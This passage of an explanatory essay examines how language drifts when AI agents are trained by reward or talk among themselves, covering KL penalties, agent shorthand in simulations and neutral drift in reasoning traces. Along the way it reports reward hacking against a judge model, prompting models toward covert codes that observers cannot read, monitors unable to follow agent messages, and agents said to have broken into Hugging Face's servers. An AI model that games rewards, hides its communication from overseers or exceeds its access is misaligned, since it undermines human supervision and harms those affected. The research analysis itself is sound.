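Suppose a novel phrasing starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the ordinary one and brings 0.1 more reward. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, raising a partner's success rate from 80% to 85% would produce that gain. With β at 0.01, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, so the odds become about 22 to 1 in favor of the novel phrasing. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, so the novel phrasing stays rare, at odds of about 7 to 1,000.

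If the phrasing earned no extra reward, its odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 for any β above zero. To become as likely as the ordinary phrasing, it needs a reward advantage of β × log 1,000, which is 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.35 with the stronger one. The penalty therefore prevents drift only when the gain in reward is small.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on a language model trained to earn high scores from another model acting as judge, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight, meaning that the model earned high scores by exploiting the first judge's flaws.

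Unlike a general fluency reward, the KL penalty can also discourage a swap of "red" and "blue". Given the French word for red, the starting model assigns "blue" a very low probability, so the swap incurs a penalty without increasing the task reward. This works only if the reference model receives the same input. Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty whose reference was a general caption model that was not given the French, and got worse English and German than with no protection against drift. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards varied output.

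An agent can still give ordinary sentences private meanings and incur little penalty. In the earlier example, always writing "The shelf has a cup on it" for the right-hand cup incurs a penalty of β × log 10, which is only 0.023 when β is 0.01. This may be one reason why the penalty only partly helped in the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, where people still did worse with the penalized speaker than with one that had no reward training.

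The formula is more reassuring for reasoning traces. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checked answers. If every correct answer earns the same reward, a clear trace and a muddled one that both end correctly have their probabilities multiplied by the same amount, so the odds between them stay the same as in the starting model.

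However, real training may not reach this solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network can more easily concentrate on a few correct outputs than reproduce the full range of them, and that a small β pushes it to concentrate. The reward does not ensure that these few outputs are clear.

The penalty adds up over every word, so it is much larger for changing a whole trace than for changing a short answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the penalty therefore pushes change into the answer when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Such a model can get more reward by changing the answer alone. If the answers are checked independently, the model may have to change its reasoning to get more of them right.

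### The penalty in current training recipes

Developers of reasoning models differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Many train with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) included a KL penalty in the original GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) removed it and reached 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for its GRPO baseline. Its step-by-step comparison attributes the gain to other changes and doesn't test the removal separately, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

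*DAPO* still limits how much each round of training rewards an increase in a word's probability. It raised this limit from 20% to 28% so that unlikely words could gain more. The limit is measured from the word's probability in the previous round, so it slows drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. For example, a word that begins at one in 1,000 and rises by 28% per round would pass 50% after 26 rounds.

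Later recipes have followed *DAPO* in leaving out the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long traces, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Where developers keep the penalty, they often make it very small. *Euston* (2026) sets β to 0.001 and says that this leaves the model substantial freedom to move. By the formula above, a phrasing that starts out 1,000 times less likely than another would need only about 0.007 more reward to become equally likely, though this is a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts β at 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes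 the penalty after 80. With this schedule, one of its models ended up about 2% more accurate than with no penalty at all, and its word choices stayed varied for about twice as long.

Some penalties with the same name don't keep a model close to human language. In its controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises distance from the recent version of the model that produced the training samples. Removing this penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse, but those models were trained from scratch and had no human language to preserve. *ARMOR* (2026) penalises distance from the best model found so far. A model could drift a long way under such a penalty, as long as each new stage scored better than the last.

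### What each method anchors

Each method limits change in the form of the messages, their meaning, or the way the partner interprets them. Only some of the methods would work for a model with no partner. In seeded iterated learning, for example, a single model could in principle imitate a trained copy of itself, although Lu and colleagues tested the method only with pairs.

| Method | What it anchors | Needs a second agent? |
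|---|---|---|
| Freezing the partner | Partner | Yes |
| Reward for matching pictures | Meaning, for things a picture shows | No |
| Continued training on human text | Form, and meaning if the text comes with its inputs | No |
| Seeded iterated learning | Mainly form | No |
| One listener with several tasks | Partner, and through it meaning | Yes |
| Separating strategy from wording | Form | No |
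| KL penalty against the starting model | Form, and meaning where a new use of words was improbable | No |

When one model writes both a reasoning trace and an answer, the KL penalty applies to the answer conditioned on the trace as well as to the trace itself. It therefore discourages the model from interpreting traces in new ways, as well as from writing them in new ways. A penalty on a speaker alone would leave a separate listener free to learn new interpretations.

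## Language-model agents that develop shorthand in conversation

The codes and drift described so far arose as training changed the agents' networks. Agents built on language models can also invent a code while they talk to each other, without further training. Several groups reported this in 2026. The agents' messages can look as strange as those of the Facebook agents, but the codes last for different reasons.

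### Conventions held in the context

A language model's context is the text it has in front of it when it chooses the next word, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any saved notes. The probability of a message m depends on this context, c, and on the network's parameters, also called its weights, θ. Training changes the weights, while conversation changes only the context:

Training: θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(m | c, θ)

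Conversation: c ← c + m

The first line is the policy gradient again, with η setting the size of each adjustment. The second line adds the new message to the text the model reads next.

Suppose two agents are sorting complaints for a shop. One writes, "Charged twice, refund already sent. I'll call these DR." From then on, both write "DR", even though nobody rewarded the abbreviation. Language models learn from human text, in which writers often define an abbreviation and then keep using it, so the definition makes "DR" a likely word in later messages. A single sentence can be enough to establish a new word in a conversation, whereas reward training would usually need many successful attempts.

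"DR" is a small invented code, since its meaning arose in the interaction. This isn't language drift in the strict sense, though, because no reward is changing the model.

A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so once its text is gone, a fresh copy of the model won't know what "DR" means. The code survives only if some of the text does, for example in an agent's saved notes, on a shared message board or in the context of another agent that is still running. It could also enter the weights if a developer later trained a model on the transcripts. By contrast, a model whose usage drifted during training carries that usage into every new conversation.

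A transcript may contain the sentence that defined "DR", so a person can learn the code as the agents did, but only if they have the earlier messages. The translation agents that wrote "punk" for a child left no such definition, because that meaning built up through many small adjustments to their weights.

Methods such as freezing a partner or penalising KL divergence don't directly address shorthand that develops in conversation, because they restrict changes to the weights, and the weights don't change during a conversation. But earlier training affects how readily a model takes up a partner's abbreviations, so the shorthand isn't fully independent of training.

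### How a group settles on a word

A group of more than two agents may use several names for the same thing. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes twenty years of research on how such groups settle on one name. Much of this research uses the Naming Game, in which agents meet in pairs and none can see what the whole group is doing.

In the standard version, the speaker uses a word it knows for some object. A listener that doesn't know the word adds it to its list. If the listener does know it, both agents delete every other word they had for that object. Suppose three agents say "cold read" and a fourth says "blind check". At first, the fourth agent hears only "cold read", and hearing it twice is usually enough to make it delete "blind check". The other three also hear mostly "cold read", because each can meet three agents and two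 of those use it. A word that more agents know succeeds more often, and each success deletes any competing words the two agents had.

In 2015 Baronchelli and Damon Centola tried a similar game with people, who earned a reward when they and a partner gave the same name to a face. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when people could meet only certain others. In a related experiment ten years later, language-model agents also formed shared conventions. The group sometimes developed a preference that its members didn't have individually, so testing one copy of a model alone may not reveal which conventions a group will adopt.

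These games require players to agree on a name, which makes conventions likely. More recent experiments gave the agents a different task and let them choose their own wording.

### An emergency with an alien patient

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for controlled experiments of this kind. Simon Kirby, a professor of language evolution at Edinburgh, helped lead the project. By default, the agents can't run programs or reach anything outside the simulation.

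In the main task described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient, and an expert doctor is available only by phone. The stranger has to describe the symptoms and how the patient responds, and the doctor has to give instructions. The patient gets worse if the two take too long to communicate. The agents also developed codes in other tasks on the platform, such as a game called Spot the Differences.

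Like Lewis's signalling game, the alien rescue depends on passing on information that only one side has, but these agents already know English and begin by using it. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an instruction that began as a full English sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" after several rounds. The other agent understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

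A string this short can carry a lot of information. If each of the four characters after the "@" can be a digit or an uppercase or lowercase letter, there are 62⁴ possible strings, or about 14.8 million. The difficulty is getting both agents to attach the same meaning to each one.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that codes arose only when the agents ran on strong models, had a reason to be brief, and had what the paper calls a "postmortem", a stage between rounds in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.

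Other findings also suggest that agents need pressure to develop shorthand. In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues observed that language-model agents in social simulations tend to be wordier and more repetitive than people, so they set out to create a more compact language for their agents. The small agents trained from scratch also wrote long messages until length carried a penalty.

The postmortem probably matters because, as in Lewis's game, neither player gains by abandoning a convention alone. A doctor who suddenly replaced "cool the left side" with "cL" during an emergency would risk losing the patient. The discussion between rounds lets both agents switch at the same time. Agents trained by reward lack this opportunity and must rely on lucky guesses that reward then strengthens.

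Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that new agents didn't need the same conditions to learn an existing code. The agents learned it just from seeing it in use, and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that couldn't have invented a code could still learn one, so a group of weaker and stronger models can end up using a code together.

Each agent may eventually lose its context, but a code can survive without any change to a model's weights if newcomers arrive before the old agents leave. Banning discussions between rounds might prevent a new code from forming, but it probably wouldn't stop an established one from spreading.

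Stengel-Eskin and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. Learning a code from others is only part of this process, so stronger evidence would be codes that keep improving as new agents replace old ones, beyond what any single group achieves in the same amount of time.

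### New languages or re-encoded English

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the agents' languages as incomprehensible to people, compositional and morphologically productive, meaning that speakers can build new words from parts, as English speakers do when they add "-ness" to an adjective. It is still an open question whether these are new languages or English in another form.

Suppose an agent used to write "Shine blue light on the left side twice" and now writes "BL2". Because this code is compositional, its partner can understand "RL3" the first time it appears, as red light on the left side three times. A person who hadn't seen the earlier rounds couldn't read the code, but each symbol stands for an English word or phrase, in the same order as in the original sentence, and a glossary of a few lines would translate every message. Like a telegram in Morse code, these messages are unreadable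 to most people but aren't in a new language.

Abbreviated English can be both compositional and hard to read, so neither property settles the question. Better evidence would be a grammatical pattern that English lacks, or a symbol for a distinction that English speakers don't normally make, such as a single symbol for "the sound got lower after the colour changed, as it did with the last patient". A glossary could explain this symbol, but only after somebody noticed what its uses had in common. Andreas and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with "neuralese", because their dictionary contained only phrases that people had used.

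The agents are harder to supervise if their shorthand also develops new meanings through use than if it only abbreviates English. A monitor that can read their discussions between rounds might find most of the abbreviations explained there, but those discussions won't be enough to explain meanings that develop through use.

Schmidt Sciences also points out that people sometimes need to take over from an agent partway through a job, which they can't do if they don't understand the earlier messages. It adds that OpenAI agents developed shorthand during the July 2026 incident in which they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

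Including people in the conversation may help keep a code readable. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people and language models learned artificial languages and used them to communicate, sometimes with each other. Codes that developed between models were similar to human ones but differed in subtle ways, such as how often one label had several meanings. Codes that developed between a person and a model were closer to human ones. Nine of the fifteen people paired with a model thought their partner was human. An earlier study, *Searching for Structure* (2024), examined how such languages change as models use them and pass them on to new learners. In both studies, the researchers supplied an artificial language at the start, so the results don't show that models would abandon English on their own.

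### Sixteen days in simulated towns

The best-known example of unrequested shorthand comes from Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company argue in *Emergence World* (2026) that most evaluations give agents one task and score them within hours. Their platform instead runs a simulated world for weeks, so that they can study behaviour that takes time to develop.

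The language findings come from the second experiment, which the company published in September 2026. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, describes eight worlds with the same rules and ten agents each. In seven worlds, all the agents ran on the same model, and in the eighth they ran on a mixture of models. Over 16 days the agents could visit more than 34 places, read real news and use more than 120 tools. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), an unsigned commentary, adds that the agents had a central bank and a reputation system, and accumulated memories. These memories could carry an expression from one day to the next.

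Within days, the researchers could no longer understand many of the messages in some worlds. The table gives the approximate peak share of such messages, except for Qwen and Mistral, where the share stayed under 5% for almost the whole run. It also shows some of the expressions the researchers deciphered.

| World | Messages hard to understand | Expression | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
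| Gemini | 55% | – | – | – |
| GPT | 50% | "clean null" | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |
| Claude | Over 40% | "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| DeepSeek | 20% | "forge-smith" | An agent that builds tools for others | – |
| Qwen | Under 5% | – | – | – |
| Mistral | Under 5% | "the ledger remembers" | Past actions will count for or against you | About 5,000 |
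| Mixed | – | "cold read" | A check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |

The table leaves out the Grok world, which collapsed on the fourth day.

The most repeated expression, "the ledger remembers", came from one of the most readable worlds. Ten agents used it about 5,000 times in 16 days, or some 31 times per agent per day, yet people could understand nearly all the messages in that world. A stock phrase may be a shared convention and still be easy to understand, especially if its ordinary meaning is a good clue to its local one.

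Messages can also be obscure without containing a convention. Baronchelli notes that some of the messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. That jargon may have meant as little to the other agents as to the researchers. A percentage of unreadable messages counts all of these together. The listening test of Lowe and colleagues could help separate them. If replacing "cold read" with another phrase changed what the receiving agent did, the expression carried information.

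SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing English, and that their sentences make sense once a reader knows what the parts mean. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, by analogy with "cold read", so the document had improved with each of three reviews. The agents had evidently begun to use "cold" to form new expressions.

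The argument works well for decoded expressions, but those are the ones most likely to support it. Fernández de Lis lists others that the researchers couldn't decipher, including "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles says the parts of the second one are recoverable. "Demurrage" is indeed a charge for holding on to something, and "ghosted" is ordinary slang, but a reader who knows what a valve is still can't tell what the agents were calling a valve.

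The differences between models are also less certain than they may look in the table. Each world ran only once, and its ten agents read each other's messages, so they aren't ten independent tests of the model. If one Gemini agent happened to start writing obscurely on the first day, the others may have copied it. The gap between 55% and under 5% is large enough that the choice of model probably matters, but repeated runs would be needed to show how much.

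SmarterArticles suggests that the reputation system may have encouraged a vocabulary about trust. This seems plausible because several of the decoded expressions are about checking claims or being held responsible for them. Agents in a town with a different economy might have developed different jargon.

### What the headlines overstated

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical of the coverage. The headline on the article by Fernández de Lis went further and gave the agents a motive, to shut humans out. The article itself is more careful and explains several of the expressions. As in 2017, the coverage exaggerated mostly by suggesting that the language was secret.

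Baronchelli writes that the Emergence agents haven't been shown to invent an entirely new language or to hide their conversations on purpose. Nobody told them to coin expressions or rewarded them for it. Any group that works together for a while develops terms that newcomers don't know, so an outsider's confusion isn't evidence of concealment. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) better describes the agents' language as familiar words used in unfamiliar ways.

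Even when described correctly, the shorthand poses a problem for supervision. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, said that observing agents isn't the same as understanding them. The researchers could see every message in the Gemini world, but at the peak they couldn't understand about half of them.

### Which expressions spread

A larger study gives a better idea of how common shared expressions are. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, tracks names that agents coined in about 2.6 million messages. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network, with 44,845 agents or accounts in all.

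The agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Lists of striking phrases from a simulation can therefore give a misleading impression of how much vocabulary the agents shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest close to the agent that had coined it. One would expect this if names spread through context, since an agent can't pick up a word it hasn't read.

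Agents in the towns and on the social network adopted shorter names more often than longer ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had found that pressure to be efficient was essential for a new code, but this preference for short names appeared in open-ended settings. The two results are compatible because choosing the shorter of two available names is a much smaller step than replacing English sentences with strings like "@D8fB".

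The names that spread through a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which agents need to mention repeatedly. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed. Separate experiments used objects with no distinguishing features, so nothing about an object could suggest a name. The agents introduced labels anyway, and independent groups settled on different ones, much as separate pairs reach different codes in Lewis's game.

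### Codes made on request

In other studies from 2026, researchers asked models for a code or built a system to produce one. These studies show what models can do when someone wants a code, but they provide little evidence of how often one would arise by itself. GlossoGen is an intermediate case because nobody asked its agents for a code, but the task discouraged long messages and gave the agents time to agree on shorter ones.

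*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that take pictures as well as text. One model acts as sender and another as receiver, and prompts steer them towards one of two variants of ordinary language: an efficient one that conveys the information needed for the task more concisely, or a covert one that makes sense to the two models but not to an outside observer. The two aims can conflict, because a long message full of misleading detail may be harder for an outsider to interpret than a short one.

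In one step of the experiment, the receiver develops its own vocabulary from the same picture, independently of the sender. If two copies of a model tend to choose the same symbols when given the same instructions and picture, they can share a code without first agreeing on it in conversation. The transcript would then contain no definitions of the symbols for an observer to find.

In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) instead aimed to reduce the computing time that reasoning takes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time to compute. In their system, several agents invent compact sets of symbols for reasoning, try them out and share them. For each new question, another component chooses which of these notations to use or combine. All this happens while the agents are answering questions, without retraining.

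According to the lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages*, the system keeps notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, and human readability is not a goal. For example, if reasoning in English took 400 tokens and got 90% of questions right, while a new notation took 150 tokens and got 89% right, the notation would probably survive even if people couldn't follow it. This selection resembles training on a reward that ignores whether the text is in English, but it produces a written notation that researchers can inspect or delete, rather than a change in the weights.

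Pei and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how many tokens any notation needs. The simplest such limit, which comes from counting, is about log N / log V tokens to distinguish N equally likely messages with a vocabulary of V tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two tokens can distinguish 10 billion messages. English uses far more than this minimum, partly because its redundancy helps readers notice and correct mistakes.

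Models can also write in a dense shorthand that other models understand but people can't read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed BabelTele, a method of prompting a model to rewrite a text in this form. According to the newsletter arxiviq's summary of *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, this shortened texts by up to 72.1% while preserving 99.5% of their meaning. Models of different designs could read the result without special training.

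These models had no earlier conversation in which to form a convention, so they must have been using what they had all learned from similar human text, such as common symbols, abbreviations and words from several languages. Another model could therefore probably translate such a text back into English, but it would need to see how the agents had used "@D8fB" to translate that.

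## Why a single model's reasoning trace can drift

Drift from reward training involves changes to a model's weights, unlike the shorthand that agents develop in conversation. Developers use this kind of training on single models that write reasoning traces. The table compares single-model training with the older experiments, in which two agents trained on a shared task.

| Condition | Two agents with a shared task | One model with a reasoning trace |
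|---|---|---|
| Who writes and who reads | Two networks | The same network |
| Do writer and reader adapt together? | Yes, unless researchers freeze one | Always |
| What earns reward | The outcome of the task | The final answer |
| Starting language | None, or English from a small set of human texts | English and other languages from an enormous amount of human text |
| Cost of length | Usually none, up to a cap | Often none, up to a cap, though some developers penalise length |
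| What the message must carry | Facts that only the writer can see | Only work that helps with the answer, since the reader also sees the question |

### Writer and reader in one network

With x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer, the log probability of trace and answer together splits into two parts:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The first part describes how the model writes its trace, and the second how it interprets the trace when it answers. The policy gradient multiplies both by the same reward. Suppose a model writes "blue" in its trace about a red coat, but still correctly answers "red". The update makes it more likely to write "blue" about red coats, and also more likely to answer "red" after reading "blue". In the translation game, these two changes happened in separate networks, but here a single update makes both, so the way a model writes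 its traces and the way it interprets them can adapt to each other.

Facebook's researchers stopped their agents from drifting together by freezing one of them. That is impossible with a single network, because the same weights are used to write and read the trace. A KL penalty limits how far both writing and reading can change, but RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped it.

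The questions may also keep the meanings of words from drifting, because they are in ordinary English and the model has to interpret "blue" correctly in a question about a blue coat. If "blue" came to mean red in its traces, the model would have to read the word one way in questions and another way in traces. A large network can learn to do that, but the questions should make it harder, much as working with several instructors made the executor in MiniRTS drift less.

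### What the trace has to do

In the translation game, the agent writing German never saw the French, so the English message had to convey the meaning in some form. A model answering a question can still see the question. If its trace is empty or misleading, the model may be able to ignore it and work from the question alone, and then a bad sentence in the trace doesn't make the answer worse.

Whether a model needs a reasoning trace depends on the task. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it writes the next word. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies a puzzle with two chains of arrows between numbered points. The model gets all the arrows in any order, plus a starting point, and has to name the point at the end of the chain that begins there. The paper proves, under standard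 assumptions about computational complexity, that no network of fixed depth can reliably solve every version of this puzzle without a trace. With a trace, a single-layer network can solve it by writing the next point, finding the arrow that begins there, and repeating.

They also prove that rewarding only the final answer can lead a one-layer model to write out the chain point by point, which anyone can follow. The reward didn't require this, since a model that went back and forth for thousands of steps before reaching the end would get the same reward. Learning became infeasible as the chains grew longer unless training included enough easy puzzles that started near the end of a chain.

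This is good evidence that outcome reward doesn't always produce obscure reasoning. But the proof assumes that the model can write only the names of points, so some of the readability comes from that assumption. The names are also useful to the model, because it finds the next arrow by looking in the question for the name it has just written. A private name for point 7 wouldn't help it do that. Ordinary wording probably helps on many real tasks for the same reason, whenever a step in the trace has to connect with something in the question.

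When a model can solve a task without its trace, reward has less influence on what the trace contains. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured the causal importance of its traces by cutting each trace off at every point, forcing an answer, and checking how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They measured sufficiency by asking a second model for the answer, once with only the trace and once with both the trace and the question, and checking whether the two answers agreed.

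Reward training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a reasoning trace did about as well or better. Both properties rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In a geometry task, the model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met. In a matrix-rearrangement task, its accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan.

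A reasoning trace can accompany a correct answer without making sense as an argument. *Beyond Semantics* reports that models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. It also reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making more of the traces valid.

### Drift that pays and neutral drift

Some changes in wording increase the reward a model receives. For example, shorter wording can help when the length of the trace is limited, because the model gets no reward if it runs out of space before answering. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on why traces contain useless text, suggests this as a reason why one OpenAI model began to leave out words such as "the" and "is". *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, which collects possible causes of odd traces, also considers the possibility that a model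 develops a new, more efficient language for reasoning. Even meaningless text can increase reward. A model stuck on one approach might do better after writing some filler, because the filler puts more text between the old approach and whatever it writes next.

Other changes don't affect the reward and spread only by chance, which is called neutral drift. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, another essay about reasoning traces, attributes the strange wording of OpenAI's o3 to a similar process. The commenter doubts that repeating a word several times was efficient, and suggests that o3's style changed because nothing encouraged it to stay humanlike.

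The two kinds of drift should leave different evidence. If one new wording is clearly the most useful, separate training runs should tend to find it, and removing it should lower accuracy. Neutral drift should take separate runs in different directions, and removing the wording it produces should have little effect on accuracy. But removal may also lower accuracy just because the remaining text is unfamiliar to the network, a problem Lowe and colleagues pointed out for deleted messages. This makes it harder to interpret findings such as the 53% fall in accuracy that *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports when traces are cut off where they become hard to read.

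### How chance can settle on one of two equal words

Suppose that at some point in its trace a model writes either "so" or "hence", each half the time, and that the choice has no effect on the answer. Let p be the probability of "so" and θ the logarithm of its odds, ln[ p / (1 − p) ]. After a batch of attempts, the policy gradient changes θ by:

Δθ = η · Σ Aᵢ (wᵢ − p)

Here wᵢ is 1 if attempt i used "so" and 0 if it used "hence", and η is the step size. Aᵢ is the reward after GRPO has compared it with the batch average. If half the attempts succeed, Aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

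The change averages zero over all possible batches, but a real batch is small. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, four with each word, and gets three right with "so" and one right with "hence". The three successes with "so" and the three failures with "hence" each add 0.5 to the sum, and the other two attempts each subtract 0.5. The sum is 2, and with η at 0.1 the probability of "so" rises from 50% to 55%. If four of the eight answers are right, at least three of them will use "so" by chance about one time in four.

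The next batch starts from 55%. It is as likely to push θ down as up, and nothing pulls θ back to its starting value, so θ takes a random walk. A typical step near 50% is about 0.14, and after 100 batches one word will typically be three or four times as likely as the other. The steps then get smaller, because the common word barely moves θ and the rare word seldom appears. At 99%, a typical step is a fifth of its size at 50%. The probability therefore moves through the middle fairly quickly and stays longer near 0% or 100%. Late in a long run, the model will usually have almost stopped using one of the words, even though both always earned the same reward.

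Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive a general version of this for a learner with two actions. If x is the probability of the first action, α the learning rate, and r₁ and r₂ the average rewards, the main systematic push on x is:

α · x (1 − x) (r₁ − r₂)

They call this term selection because it matches the natural selection term in a standard equation of population genetics. When the rewards are equal, the term vanishes and leaves a random part, which they compare to random genetic drift. Their version of the policy gradient takes larger steps after rare actions than the ordinary version does, which adds another term, resembling mutation, that pushes x back from the extremes.

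The random, neutral part of the drift comes only from questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. If all eight attempts at a question succeed, or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no change.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to train a learner to choose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct and earned the same reward. The three started out equally likely, but in each of five runs one of them came to dominate. The first correct output dominated in three runs, the second in one and the third in one.

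Their example includes an effect that is absent from the example of "so" and "hence". The correct outputs compete with 17 wrong ones, and while the learner still makes mistakes, each correct output gains in proportion to how often the learner already produces it. A small lead therefore tends to grow. Once an output becomes much rarer than one in K, where K is the number of attempts in a batch, it almost never appears, so it can hardly recover.

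When the three correct outputs instead started with shares of 41%, 32% and 27%, the leader won all five runs. A model trained on human text also starts with ordinary phrasings far ahead of strange ones, so the same process should usually strengthen the ordinary ones. Neutral drift should therefore narrow the model's English, for example by dropping "hence" in favor of "so", long before it replaces English with something else.

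Rare wordings can still be rewarded by chance, since a long trace contains thousands of choices. A comment on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* quotes a report by Meta on training a model to write code. Gibberish usually lowered rewards and became less common early on, but it could increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced".

Training also leaves plenty of room for such changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that most updates go to problems the model can already solve at least occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so more training can improve that chance only a little. The updates still keep shifting probability among solutions the model could already reach.

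Lochab and colleagues propose giving extra credit to correct responses that the model rarely produces. This kept its solutions more varied, with up to 45% more diversity in the equations they used. It wouldn't necessarily keep them readable, since a correct response may be rare because its wording is odd.

### Text that happens to accompany success

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of a trace may be left over from training, because reward strengthens the harmless sentences in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. Reward strengthens pointless messages in a winning dialogue in the same way.

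The essay's main evidence comes from a task in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original experiment, then made it give a recommendation without first writing a reasoning trace. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its usual instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation, compared with 50% for random guessing.

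The model had evidently learned much of the rule without needing the trace. The essay plausibly attributes the remaining gap of 18 to 26 points to the unfamiliar format, but the trace may also have helped. The experiment shows that a model can keep writing text with little connection to its decision, and reward does little to control the wording of such text. It doesn't show a change of language, because the surplus text was in ordinary English.

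In the original loan experiments, what a trace mentioned after training also depended on the model's habits before training. An untrained model that mentioned income tended to decide correctly when the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, but wrongly when the rule was to approve those with a negative net income. In general, training made the model mention the relevant fact more often if mentioning it had gone with correct answers at the start, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones.

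The essay's argument needs a qualification for words that don't affect the reward. Any alternative word at the same point in the trace would have earned the same reward, so the updates that make each word more or less likely cancel on average. Useless text can still spread through noise, as "so" did. It can also spread because a network's weights are shared, so an update that strengthens a useful habit may also strengthen an unrelated one.

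### Sullivan and Koller's definition

In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller offered the most direct treatment so far of whether reward for correct answers can make a single model's language drift. They define the drift of a model π as:

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

P(· | x) gives the probability that people would write each possible trace and answer to question x, and E averages over questions. Nobody can calculate P, so it is treated as fixed but unknown.

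The human distribution comes first here, whereas the usual KL penalty puts the trained model first. The order matters. With the human distribution first, the divergence is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Every human text then has half its normal probability, so the drift is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Now suppose people use "so" and "hence" equally often, and a model that otherwise writes as they do chooses "so" 99.9% of the time. That one choice contributes:

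½ ln( 0.5 / 0.999 ) + ½ ln( 0.5 / 0.001 ) ≈ 2.76 nats

By this definition, the perfectly readable model has drifted four times as far as the one that writes gibberish half the time, because the definition measures distance from the whole range of what people write, not how well a person can follow the text.

### Three theorems

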